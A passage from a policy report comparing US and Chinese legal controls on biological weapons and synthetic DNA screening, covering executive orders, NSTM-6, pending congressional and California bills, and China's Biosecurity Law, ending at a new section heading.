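| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
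| Benchtop machines | Built-in screening from 13 October 2026 | Machine refuses any job without a screener's approval |
| Consequences for funding recipients | No specific penalty in the Energy Department's award term | Loss of funding, up to 5 years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability |

The 50-nucleotide threshold was already part of the old framework's second stage, so it is a smaller change than it looks. The larger change is that the government will test whether screening works. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in the journal Science. The summary's claim that the United States is turning a voluntary practice into a requirement for the first time is overstated, because the Energy Department had been telling its officers since November 2024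 to put a purchasing requirement into awards.

The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, makes the financial risk much larger. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A false statement counts only if it is "material", meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. Executive Order 14292 therefore requires recipients to agree in advance that compliance is material to payment. A university that falsely certified its compliance would find it harder to argue in court that the falsehood was a technicality. The July 2026 research policy uses the same mechanism.

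An agency can also withdraw current funding immediately and bar the recipient from new life-science funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This may deter a university that depends on NIH grants more than a modest statutory fine would. But these terms bind only the recipient. The president can change the policy for future awards, and Executive Order 14292 gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

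NSTM-6 takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. In the meantime, it is unclear what counts as compliance for every purchase, because NIST has to write standards and verify screeners before the new system can fully replace the old statements. Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Under the policy, NIST's duties depend on available funding, so the system could stall without anyone revoking it.

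### The timeline

The table puts the two histories together. Delays run from the deadlines in Executive Order 14292 to the date of release.

| Rule | Instrument | Date | Fate | Gap or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research policy of 2024 | OSTP policy, applied as a funding condition | Released May 2024; due to take effect 6 May 2025 | NIH withdrew its implementation on 7 May 2025; the July 2026 policy replaced it | Almost 15 months between its start date and the release of its replacement |
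| DNA screening framework | OSTP framework, applied as a funding condition | Released 29 April 2024; took effect 26 April 2025 | NSTM-6 replaced it | No formal suspension found; status uncertain for 18 months |
| Executive Order 14292 | Executive order | 5 May 2025 | Basis for both replacements | None |
| NIH pause on dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding condition | 7 May 2025 | Continued after July 2026, pending guidance and a review body | None |
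| Policy on high-risk life sciences research | Government-wide policy, applied as a funding condition | Released 28 July 2026 | Needed agency guidance to operate fully | 329 days late |
| NSTM-6 | National policy, applied as a funding condition | 5 November 2026 | Phasing in until October 2027 | 459 days late |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | Task in Executive Order 14292 | Due 1 November 2025 | No published strategy found | More than a year overdue |

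The delays show that a deadline in an executive order puts little pressure on the White House. OSTP missed two deadlines by most of a year or more, and the order provided no penalty and no way for anyone outside the government to compel it to act. The administration had not necessarily lost interest in biological risk, since both replacements are more demanding than the rules they replaced.

### What funding conditions leave uncovered

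Federal funding gives the government some influence over private research. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that receives any federal life-science money must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research that it pays for with other money, and report it to its main federal funder each year. The policy "strongly encourages" these institutions to make plans to prevent and stop that research, but does not prohibit it. The policy similarly encourages companies and laboratories with no federal money, and warns that ignoring this could affect future funding and contracts.

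The gap is larger for DNA orders. NTI notes that NSTM-6 does not cover purchases by privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both federal grantees and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Someone who wanted DNA for an attack could look for such a supplier and would not need a federal grant.

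According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. The old framework's second stage asked each supplier to watch for split orders from the same customer, but a supplier cannot see what that customer has bought elsewhere.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to other limits in the same article. The policy covers newly made benchtop machines, but many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy those back or offer trade-ins. Researchers can also modify a pathogen's DNA without ordering a new sequence.

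Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only inside the United States. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions for selling into the American market may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening for commercial reasons, without a diplomatic agreement. This seems plausible for companies that sell a lot to American universities, but the conditions would have much less effect on suppliers that sell mainly in their home market, which matter most for an agreement with China.

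Trump's order called for a strategy by 1 November 2025 to cover the gap in private research, including DNA orders outside federally funded settings, but the White House does not appear to have published one. The best evidence that the work was unfinished is a footnote in the July 2026 research policy, written 261 days after the deadline. In it, the U.S. Government says that a group of agencies "will" explore further regulation or legislation, including for privately funded research. It also says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities requires additional action by Congress.

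This means the United States could not truthfully promise in a matching declaration that federal law requires every American DNA supplier to screen its orders. It could promise only that it requires screening when researchers spend federal life-science money, and from October 2027 it should be able to cite certified suppliers as evidence. Bills before Congress would extend screening to private customers, which NSTM-6 alone cannot do.

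## Which US biosecurity duties rest on statute?

Congress has written two sets of biosecurity rules into statute: the criminal ban on biological weapons and the controls on listed pathogens and toxins. Both apply whether or not someone takes federal money, and a president cannot revoke either. No federal statute requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The bills that would require it will lapse unless Congress passes them before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

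### The criminal ban on biological weapons

Congress passed the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* to implement the BWC and protect the country against biological terrorism. Despite the year in its title, the act became law in May 1990, 15 years after the treaty entered into force.

The main offence is in section 175 of title 18, the federal criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) sets a penalty of up to life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The same penalty applies to attempts, threats and conspiracies, and to knowingly helping a foreign state or any organisation do so. The law also applies abroad if the offender or the victim is American.

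The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* exempts peaceful purposes through its definition of "for use as a weapon", which since 2001 has included any development, production or possession for purposes other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". A prosecutor therefore seems to need to prove only that the purpose was not peaceful, not that an attack was planned. Also in 2001, Congress added a lesser offence, with up to 10 years in prison, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

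It is less clear how far section 175 restrains the government's own programmes. The section applies to "whoever" commits the offence and does not exempt officials. Congress did write exemptions into two neighbouring sections. One bars certain people from having listed pathogens, but not in "any duly authorized United States governmental activity". The other bans work with the smallpox virus except under the health secretary's authority. This suggests that Congress did not mean to exempt officials from section 175, but American courts usually presume that general words such as "whoever" exclude the government itself. The law is therefore more likely to reach individual officials and contractors than an agency.

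A defensive programme could also rely on the word "protective". The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* treats protective work and genuine research as exempt from section 175 generally. Section 175 does not name anyone to decide when research on an enemy's possible weapons stops being protective. In practice, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute.

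Even so, section 175 changes the comparison with China for a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. If the United States made that promise, a federal statute would already bind anyone who might do the work, and a later president could not make it lawful by revoking an executive order. The claim that American rules rest mainly on executive action is therefore wrong about restraint, but much closer to the truth about what private suppliers and AI developers must do. For example, section 175 does not require an AI company to test its models, and a company whose model helped an attacker would probably not have broken this law unless it knew it was helping.

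The ban has lasted 36 years, and Congress has mostly broadened it, adding attempts, threats and conspiracies in 1996 and the possession offence in 2001. This record is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because there is no sign that any president in that time wanted the ban repealed.

### Listed pathogens and toxins

The second set of duties comes from the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which became law in June 2002. It requires the health secretary to keep a list of agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and to review the list at least every two years. The act's agricultural provisions provide for a similar list of threats to animals and plants. Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register, unless the regulations exempt them. The Federal Select Agent Program runs this system.

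Congress attached criminal penalties to the lists and later added a separate law on smallpox. The table shows the main offences.

| Offence | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Developing or having a biological agent for use as a weapon | Up to life |
| Having an agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies | Up to 10 years |
| Having a listed agent as a "restricted person" | Up to 10 years |
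| Having a listed agent without registering, or passing one to someone unregistered | Up to 5 years |
| Making, having or using smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority | At least 25 years, up to life |

"Restricted persons" include people with convictions for serious crimes, fugitives, and some nationals of countries that the United States says have repeatedly supported terrorism.

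The 2004 smallpox law is the closest Congress has come to regulating synthetic DNA. It bans synthesising the virus as well as possessing it, and it covers any derivative of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. Even a private laboratory with no federal grant would commit a crime if it knowingly built the virus or such a derivative. But the law does not require DNA suppliers to find out what their customers are building.

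The registration system also has a gap that matters for AI, because it applies only to listed agents and a newly designed pathogen could fall outside it until an agency listed it. Section 175 does not depend on a list, so it would apply to the new pathogen immediately, but only if someone had it for a non-peaceful purpose. A careless researcher with good intentions could therefore work with an unlisted pathogen without being covered by either law.

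### What the executive can change without Congress

A president cannot abolish the registration system, but agencies decide much of what it covers. If the health department took a pathogen off its list, the penalty for holding it without registration would no longer apply. The department would normally have to go through notice and comment first, which takes longer than revoking an order.

Congress has twice had to fix the statute's reference to the list. In 2004, according to the U.S. Code, it replaced a reference to an older version of the list with references to particular sections of the new regulations. In 2019 it changed the reference again to cover the whole of the relevant part of the regulations. The broader reference is safer because it still works if the department moves an agent from one section to another.

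The administration also controls how strictly it enforces the rules. It proposes the budget for inspections, assigns the staff and decides which violations to prosecute. A statute can stay in force while inspections become rare, and a foreign government would find this decline harder to notice than a revocation.

Statutory deadlines are somewhat stronger than deadlines in executive orders. Agencies miss both, but when an agency fails to carry out a duty that Congress imposed, someone harmed by the failure can ask a court to order the agency to act. Nobody could do that when the White House missed its deadlines under Executive Order 14292.

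### What the Senate bill would require of DNA suppliers

The most detailed proposal for mandatory screening is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican, Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would cover anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or sells synthesis machines to them, including resellers. It would apply regardless of who paid for the order.

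This definition depends on where the customer is. A Chinese company that sold DNA to American laboratories would have to comply, although an American court might struggle to enforce a judgment against it. An American company that sold only to foreign customers would not be covered. NTI wants the final law to include sales to foreign customers, which would matter if the United States promised China that all American suppliers screen.

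The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write the detailed rules, in coordination with the head of NIST. Suppliers would have to screen orders for "sequences of concern" and check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate need. Commerce would keep the list of sequences, take suggestions from the public and have a fast procedure for adding a sequence provisionally. The bill sets no minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must check, so Commerce would have to choose one.

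Commerce would also have to set up audits, with test orders at random intervals to see whether suppliers catch them. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status.

Under NSTM-6, a customer can still split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. To address this, one provision of the bill would let suppliers send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and could find pieces of the same sequence in orders to different companies. Whether this works would depend on Commerce's rules, because a system that receives only the orders suppliers already find suspicious could miss fragments that look harmless.

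Under the bill, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or to award civil damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company or other organisation. Both limits would rise with inflation, but the text does not specify whether they apply to each violation or to a whole case. A violator would also lose the right to sell to federally funded customers, which might deter a large supplier more than a single payment of $750,000. That purchasing rule would apply to anyone who receives federal funds, whereas NSTM-6 applies only to life-science funding.

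The bill would replace only voluntary earlier federal guidance on screening. Cotton and Klobuchar introduced it nine months before NSTM-6, which is compulsory for grantees and so would probably stay in force. Unless Congress or the White House merged the two, a university could face one set of rules from Commerce and another from its funding agency. Unlike NSTM-6, the bill does not explicitly require record-keeping.

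The text also has smaller drafting problems. For instance, the section on penalties refers to a grace period in a paragraph that does not exist. Committees usually fix such mistakes, but these mistakes show that the text is not yet ready to become law.

### Where the bills stand

The House has its own bill on mandatory screening, H.R. 10197, which NTI describes as bipartisan. It was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Its official title refers to nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it relies on Congress's power over trade. That power can reach private sales as well as federally funded ones.

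NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to combine them early in the next Congress. In NTI's proposed version, Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screening tools, including against AI-designed sequences.

The bill that has gone furthest, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would not require anyone to screen. It would support work on technical standards that companies could choose to follow. The House Science Committee says in *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* that the bill "strengthens biosecurity without regulation". Representative Babin moved to pass it under a fast House procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. It went to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic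 Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Require suppliers to screen orders and customers | Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029 | Support voluntary screening standards | Passed the House; in the Senate |
| California AB 1864 | Require suppliers in the state's market to follow a federal framework | Before both chambers for floor action in August 2026; governor's decision unclear |

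All three federal bills will expire on 3 January 2027 if they have not passed both chambers by then. Supporters can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and must start again, even if one chamber has already passed it. H.R. 3029 has already been reintroduced once, as wtfvote.us' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* lists it as identical to H.R. 9194 from the previous Congress. An earlier bill on mandatory screening, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, made less progress. The House referred it to a health subcommittee in July 2023, and Congress Docket, an online bill tracker, lists no later action.

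### California's bill

California's legislature has tried to regulate DNA suppliers without waiting for Congress. AB 1864, by Assembly member Marc Berman, would ban companies from selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal screening framework. The bill would turn a condition of federal funding into a legal duty for every supplier selling there, regardless of the customer.

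The penalty grew as the bill moved forward. The May 2026 version set a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). A later summary, CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1864*, gives a penalty of up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. It also lists floor sessions on the bill in the Senate on 19 August and the Assembly on 20 August. It is unclear whether the governor signed the bill.

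The May version also shows how a statute can become outdated. It made the September 2024 revision of the framework the "sole operative version", according to the California Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026), so later federal revisions would not count. The White House replaced that framework less than six months later, so if California had enacted the May text, state law would now require suppliers to follow an abandoned federal standard. The legislature may have seen the problem. GovBuddy's *AB 1864*, last checked in October 2026, describes the standard more broadly as one based on federal law, regulations or guidance.

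### The case for a federal statute

Some lawmakers wanted a statute even while the executive branch was adopting measures they supported. After Biden signed his AI order, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts said it advanced measures from the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which he had sponsored with Representative Anna Eshoo. He said he would keep working to pass the bill, according to a press release from Julia Brownley's office, *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which made the argument for legislation much stronger, since a president's order does not bind the next president.

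The advocacy group ARI warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) of "policy whiplash between administrations", which could weaken the market incentives for suppliers to adopt screening. A company that expects a rule to disappear after the next election has less reason to pay for the software and staff to comply with it.

Many DNA companies also want a binding rule. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741. Gammack also supports the bill and objects to the current honour system, arguing that one supplier's failure can undo the work of the rest. He credits California for acting but warns that customers could easily get around state-by-state rules.

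AI companies have joined them. In June 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) reported an open letter in which 69 AI and national security leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, urged Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Their support is politically useful, but it is easy for AI developers to give because DNA suppliers would bear the main costs.

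### The objections

A law can change too slowly to keep up with a fast-moving technology. Hopkins lists keeping the rules adaptive among the main challenges for screening policy, and California's May text shows what can go wrong. S. 3741 addresses this by leaving the technical details to Commerce and requiring a review at least every two years. ARI similarly wants Congress to write an update process into law so that agencies can respond to new threats without new legislation.

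That solution gives up some durability. Under S. 3741, a later administration could shorten the list of sequences or make the audits easier if it followed the procedure for changing a regulation, but it could not lawfully drop the duty to screen. The statute would therefore guarantee to a partner such as China that American suppliers had to screen, but it would not guarantee the quality of the screening.

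Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the agency that regulates it. The companies asking for rules are mostly ones that already screen, so a mandate would cost them less than a new competitor. Aclid, which supports the bill, sells screening software and would gain customers. S. 3741 would also have Commerce consult industry experts on which sequences belong on the list. The companies may still be right about the risk, and the bill's random tests would limit suppliers' ability to write rules that suit themselves. But Commerce would still need advisers who don't sell DNA or screening software.

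Congress is the most immediate obstacle. Mandatory screening has had sponsors from both parties and support from industry, but the Securing Gene Synthesis Act stalled in 2023. Of the three current federal bills, only the voluntary one has passed a chamber. Even if the new Congress passed the text of S. 3741 in the spring of 2027, Commerce would have until the spring of 2028 to write the rules. Until then, a president who promised China that American suppliers screen their orders would have to rely on NSTM-6 and on companies that screen by choice.

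## What does China's Biosecurity Law require?

China's Biosecurity Law bans biological weapons and makes every organisation that does biotechnology research responsible for the safety of that research, regardless of who funds it. The law leaves the armed forces to separate military rules, and some of its most specific duties depend on lists that ministries have to write. It does not mention AI or require suppliers to screen DNA orders.

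### Scope and structure

The NPC Standing Committee adopted the law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. A 2024 amendment mainly moved responsibilities between ministries, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026), a compliance guide for drug companies. The articles on weapons and the armed forces have not changed since 2020.

The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (NPC Standing Committee, 2020; NPC English translation) has 88 articles in ten chapters. They cover epidemics, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories, human genetic resources, invasive species, antimicrobial resistance, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Bioterrorism and biological weapons share one chapter of five articles, two of which are about cleaning up after attacks and past wars.

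The drafters wanted a general law above the narrower laws and regulations China already had. A foreign government looking for a detailed Chinese rule will therefore often find it in another document, sometimes one older than the Biosecurity Law.

The law also covers privately funded work, unlike American funding conditions. Officials can enter a site, copy its records and seize equipment. The NPC Standing Committee gave ministries the power to review any major biological project that may affect national security.

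Article 6 requires the state to fulfil its obligations under treaties that China has joined, including the BWC. This duty would not cover a matching declaration, which is not a treaty. The article also directs the state to take an active part in writing international biosecurity rules. Chinese diplomats could cite that provision as a reason to negotiate a declaration, but it would not legally oblige China to keep one.

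### The ban on biological weapons

Article 61 of the law, which the NPC Standing Committee passed, prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also prohibits inciting, funding or helping others to obtain them "in any way". The ban took effect with the law and does not depend on any list or ministry rule.

Article 85 defines biological weapons in almost the same terms as the BWC. Its English translation is garbled and could be read as treating any biological agent as a weapon, but the Chinese original, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020), is clearer. As in the treaty, agents count as weapons if their type and quantity have no peaceful purpose, however they were made, so the ban can also cover agents designed with AI. Defensive research remains legal, but the law does not define its limits.

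Article 61 is slightly broader than Article I of the BWC, which does not expressly mention use. The law's definition of bioterrorism requires a political aim, so someone who released a pathogen out of personal revenge would not meet it, but could still break Article 61 and the Criminal Law.

Article 62 requires ministries to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that terrorists or weapon makers could use. Article 63 requires ministries and military bodies to monitor the manufacture, trade, transfer and release of such items.

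### The armed forces

Article 87 leaves the biosecurity activities of the People's Liberation Army and the People's Armed Police to the Central Military Commission, which must regulate them separately "under the principles provided by this Law". Xi Jinping chairs the commission, which commands both forces.

It is unclear whether the ban in Article 61 is one of those principles. One can argue that the commission could not lawfully approve a biological weapon, because Article 61 makes no exception for soldiers and Article 87 deals with who writes the military's rules. But Article 3 names the law's principles, and they are general: putting people first, preventing risk, managing activities by category, and coordination. A lawyer for the military could argue that the commission has to follow only these. The BWC binds China on either reading, but the domestic ban is less certain for the armed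 forces than for everyone else.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than interpretation. The law gives its inspection powers to civilian departments, and Article 87 makes it doubtful that those departments could inspect a military laboratory. The law sets no deadline for the Central Military Commission to issue the military rules and does not require it to publish them. It is unclear whether the commission has issued any. Article 86 also requires biosecurity information classified as a state secret to be kept confidential.

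China's law leaves the regulation of military activities to the military, which matters most for a promise that a government will not use AI to develop biological weapons. China could cite Article 61 to show that its companies and universities may not do such work. For its armed forces, which would be the most likely to run a weapons programme, it would have to rely on the Biological Weapons Convention and on rules that foreigners may never see. The American ban in section 175 leaves a similar doubt about government programmes, but it does not leave the matter to the military.

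A civilian university working under a military contract would probably still have to follow the ordinary law, because Article 87 covers the activities of the two forces themselves.

The military also takes part in the civilian system, through a committee that coordinates national biosecurity work. Military bodies sit on it with the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries. This gives the foreign ministry a regular forum to raise a diplomatic promise with the armed forces, but the law gives the ministry no authority over them.

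### Penalties

The law sets no specific penalty for violating Article 61. Article 82 provides only that anyone whose violation amounts to a crime is criminally liable, so the prison terms have to come from the Criminal Law.

The 2019 draft of the Biosecurity Law contained its own criminal penalties because the drafters believed that the Criminal Law had no provisions on biological crime. In April 2020 a legislative committee removed these penalties to keep all crimes in one code, and said it would deal with them in the next amendment to the Criminal Law.

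That amendment made it a crime to illegally collect Chinese genetic resources or smuggle them abroad in serious cases that harm public health or the public interest, according to Mondaq. It did not create a separate offence of developing a biological weapon. Prosecutors would have to rely on older articles, which since 2001 have punished people who endanger public safety by illegally making, trading, transporting, storing or releasing infectious pathogens or poisonous substances. The maximum penalty is death. The drafters had therefore overstated the gap in 2019, but China still lacks an offence that matches the wording of Article 61. Prosecutors would have to show danger to the public, and proving that an agent had no peaceful purpose might not be enough.

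The Biosecurity Law's own penalties are administrative, meaning officials impose them without a criminal trial. The table shows the main penalties for organisations.

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology work that the state prohibits (Article 74) | 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan |
| Breaking national safety rules for biotechnology research (Article 75) | Up to 200,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan if the violator refuses to stop or causes serious harm |
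| Experiments on highly dangerous pathogens without approval, or in a laboratory of the wrong level (Article 76) | An order to stop, destruction or surrender of the pathogen, and a warning |
| Buying listed equipment or agents without registering them (Article 78) | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Collecting human genetic resources without approval (Article 79) | 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or 5 to 10 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan |

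The largest fixed fine, 10 million yuan, is about $1.5 million. Article 74 also allows officials to ban the people responsible from the field for ten years to life, which might deter a scientist more than the fine. Article 74 could also apply to a violation of Article 61, since developing a weapon is presumably biotechnology work that the state prohibits.

The penalties are sometimes out of proportion to the danger. A laboratory that collects blood samples for genetic research without approval faces a fine of at least 500,000 yuan, while one that experiments on a highly dangerous pathogen without approval faces no fine under Article 76. If disease spreads as a result, the managers can lose their jobs. Other laws and regulations may add penalties, but the contrast suggests that lawmakers worried at least as much about losing control of genetic resources as about laboratory accidents.

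### Which research duties apply at once

Mondaq's guide distinguishes duties that the law imposes directly from systems that need further rules. Both kinds appear in Chapter IV, on biotechnology research.

Article 34 prohibits biotechnology research, development and use that endangers public health or damages ecosystems. This is broader than the American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, because it also covers private work. But it is much vaguer, because it gives no test for deciding when research is too dangerous, while the American policy lists seven outcomes that reviewers must look for. Chinese officials can use Article 34 against almost any reckless experiment, but a foreign government cannot predict from the text which experiments they would stop.

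Article 35 also applies directly. Every organisation that does biotechnology work must take measures to control risks, train its staff, follow up on projects and report regularly. Chapter V adds direct duties for pathogen laboratories. For instance, individuals may not set up such a laboratory or experiment on pathogens on their own.

Article 46, in Chapter V, forbids unapproved experiments on pathogens that have not yet been found in China or that the authorities have declared eradicated. This rule may be useful against new threats, because a newly designed pathogen would arguably count as one not yet found in China. The American registration system, by contrast, does not cover a new pathogen until an agency lists it.

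Other duties in Chapter IV depend on ministries:

- **Risk classes.** Article 36 tells ministries to sort research into high, medium and low risk and to publish the standards and catalogues. Under Article 38, only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. They need to obtain approval or notify the authorities, assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan.
- **Controlled items.** Article 39 requires buyers of "important equipment" and "special biological agents" to register them and notify the authorities, and bans individuals from owning them. It applies only to items on a control list.

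Under Article 37, researchers must also judge the risk class of their own work, so the duty to classify research remains even if a ministry has no catalogue. But without one, two laboratories could reach different answers about the same experiment, and neither could be sure whether it needed approval.

### The state of the implementing rules

Five years after the law took effect, ministries and the State Council had filled in some parts much more fully than others.

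| Subject | Implementing rule | Rank | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research risk classes (Articles 36 to 38) | Measures on the safety of biotechnology research | Science ministry document | 2017, before the law |
| Control list of equipment and agents (Article 39) | None identified | | |
| Clinical research on new biomedical techniques (Article 40) | Regulation on clinical research and use | State Council regulation | May 2026 |
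| Pathogen laboratories (Chapter V) | Regulation on laboratory biosafety | State Council regulation | 2004, revised in December 2024 |
| Human genetic resources (Chapter VI) | Regulation, with detailed ministry rules | State Council regulation and ministry rules | 2019 and 2023; ministry rules revised in November 2026 |
| Items useful for weapons (Article 62) | Export control regulation and list | State Council regulation and ministry list | 2002, replaced in 2024 |
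| DNA synthesis screening | None identified | | |

The science ministry's measures on research safety are the weakest of the rules in the table. They are an administrative document ranked below a formal ministry rule, so they cannot create fines of their own. Mondaq's guide for drug companies treats them as still in force and says they make the science ministry responsible for setting risk levels. The guide does not mention a newer catalogue under Article 36 or a control list under Article 39. Drug companies would need to know about both, so the omission is some evidence, though not proof, that neither exists.

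The export controls partly serve the purpose of Article 62, because they list organisms and equipment that could help someone make a weapon. However, they apply only when these items leave China, so they do not stop a Chinese customer from buying them from a Chinese supplier.

The law's most important gap for a matching declaration is the lack of specific rules for screening DNA orders. Article 35 may require DNA companies to control the risks of their work, since the law's definition of biotechnology includes synthesising organisms. But this general duty doesn't specify which sequences a supplier must check, how to verify a customer or when to call the police. The text is therefore consistent with ChinaTalk's statement that China has no mandatory national screening regime.

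Ministries could probably close part of this gap without new legislation. If they put benchtop DNA synthesisers on the Article 39 list, buyers would have to register the machines and individuals could not own them. It is less clear whether they could list dangerous DNA sequences, because the law defines biological agents as animals, plants, microorganisms, toxins and "other bioactive substances", and a short piece of DNA may not be any of these.

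The State Council planned to write or revise 24 regulations in 2026, but none on DNA synthesis or the safety of biotechnology research, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan allows for other urgent national security projects, and a ministry could act on its own, so a screening rule could still appear with little notice.

### How a ministry fills in a statutory duty

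The rules on human genetic resources show how this works when ministries do act. These resources are human tissues and cells that contain genetic material, and the data that comes from them. The rules are more detailed than those for any other part of the law, but they have little to do with weapons. China regulates these resources mainly to keep control of its population's genetic data.

Article 56 requires approval to collect human genetic samples from important family lines or particular regions, or in types and amounts that the responsible ministry specifies. It also requires approval to store samples, use them in international research or send them abroad. Foreign organisations may not collect or store them in China. Article 57 requires anyone who gives genetic information to a foreign organisation to notify the authorities first and give them a copy of the information.

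Part of this system is older than the law. 国务院's *中华人民共和国人类遗传资源管理条例* (2019), the State Council's regulation on human genetic resources, took effect in July 2019. 科技部's *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则* (2023), the science ministry's detailed rules for implementing that regulation, took effect in July 2023, more than two years after the law. The rules cite both the Biosecurity Law and the regulation as their legal basis.

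The ministry's 2023 rules changed what the law meant in practice. The law defines genetic information broadly, as data and other information produced from genetic materials, but the ministry excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data, so companies no longer had to report those data before sharing them with foreign partners. The rules also treat a company in China as foreign if an overseas organisation or individual owns more than half of it or controls it in another way, according to Mondaq's *China Unveils Implementing Rules On The Administration Of Human Genetic Resources* (2023). The ministry added a security review for sharing the gene sequences of more than 500 people.

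The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, took over responsibility for the system in May 2024 but kept using the science ministry's rules for another two and a half years. In May 2026 it published a draft revision, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）*, which still excluded clinical and protein data but expressly added other kinds of genetic sequence data to the rules' coverage, such as records of which genes are active in a cell.

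Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun thought the draft would mostly reduce the burden on companies. In *重磅！人遗监管释放松绑信号*, 顾, 郑 and colleagues (2026) point to a same-day procedure for registering international clinical trials if no genetic information leaves China, and to the commission's stated aim of controlling what needs control and freeing up the rest.

The commission published the final rules on 11 November 2026. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) says they tighten safeguards for personal information and national biosecurity while simplifying procedures. *Trung Quốc điều chỉnh quy định quản lý nguồn gen người*, from Vietnam's state radio VOV, adds that the rules have 61 articles and provide for emergency and fast-track approvals. The authorities enforce this part of the law. In 2025, customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a network that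 had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women out of the country, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*.

This history shows that Chinese ministries can turn a short article into a working system with permits, thresholds and penalties. It also shows that a ministry can narrow or widen a duty without any change to the article. If China promised in a matching declaration to screen DNA orders and cited the Biosecurity Law, the United States would therefore need to watch the ministry's rules at least as closely as the statute.

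### AI

None of the law's 88 articles mentions AI, and neither Xinhua nor VOV mentions it in describing the November 2026 rules. Those rules affect AI indirectly, because developers need large amounts of health and genetic data. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control* describes how China wants to use such data for AI at home while tightly controlling sensitive genetic data that might go abroad. These controls limit what foreign developers can train their models on, but they do not require anyone to test whether a model could help make a pathogen.

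Some of the law's general wording could still apply to AI. A person who knowingly used a model to help someone build a biological weapon would break Article 61, which bans help of any kind. The lists under Article 62 can include technology as well as organisms and equipment, so ministries could add AI design tools to them. But no article requires a developer to assess a model before release, report dangerous results or block dangerous requests.

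Such duties would fit more naturally in China's planned AI legislation. According to China IP Law Update, the State Council promised in its 2026 plan to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, but it listed no AI bill among the 14 drafts it intended to send to the NPC Standing Committee that year.

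## How firmly does the statute bind the Chinese government?

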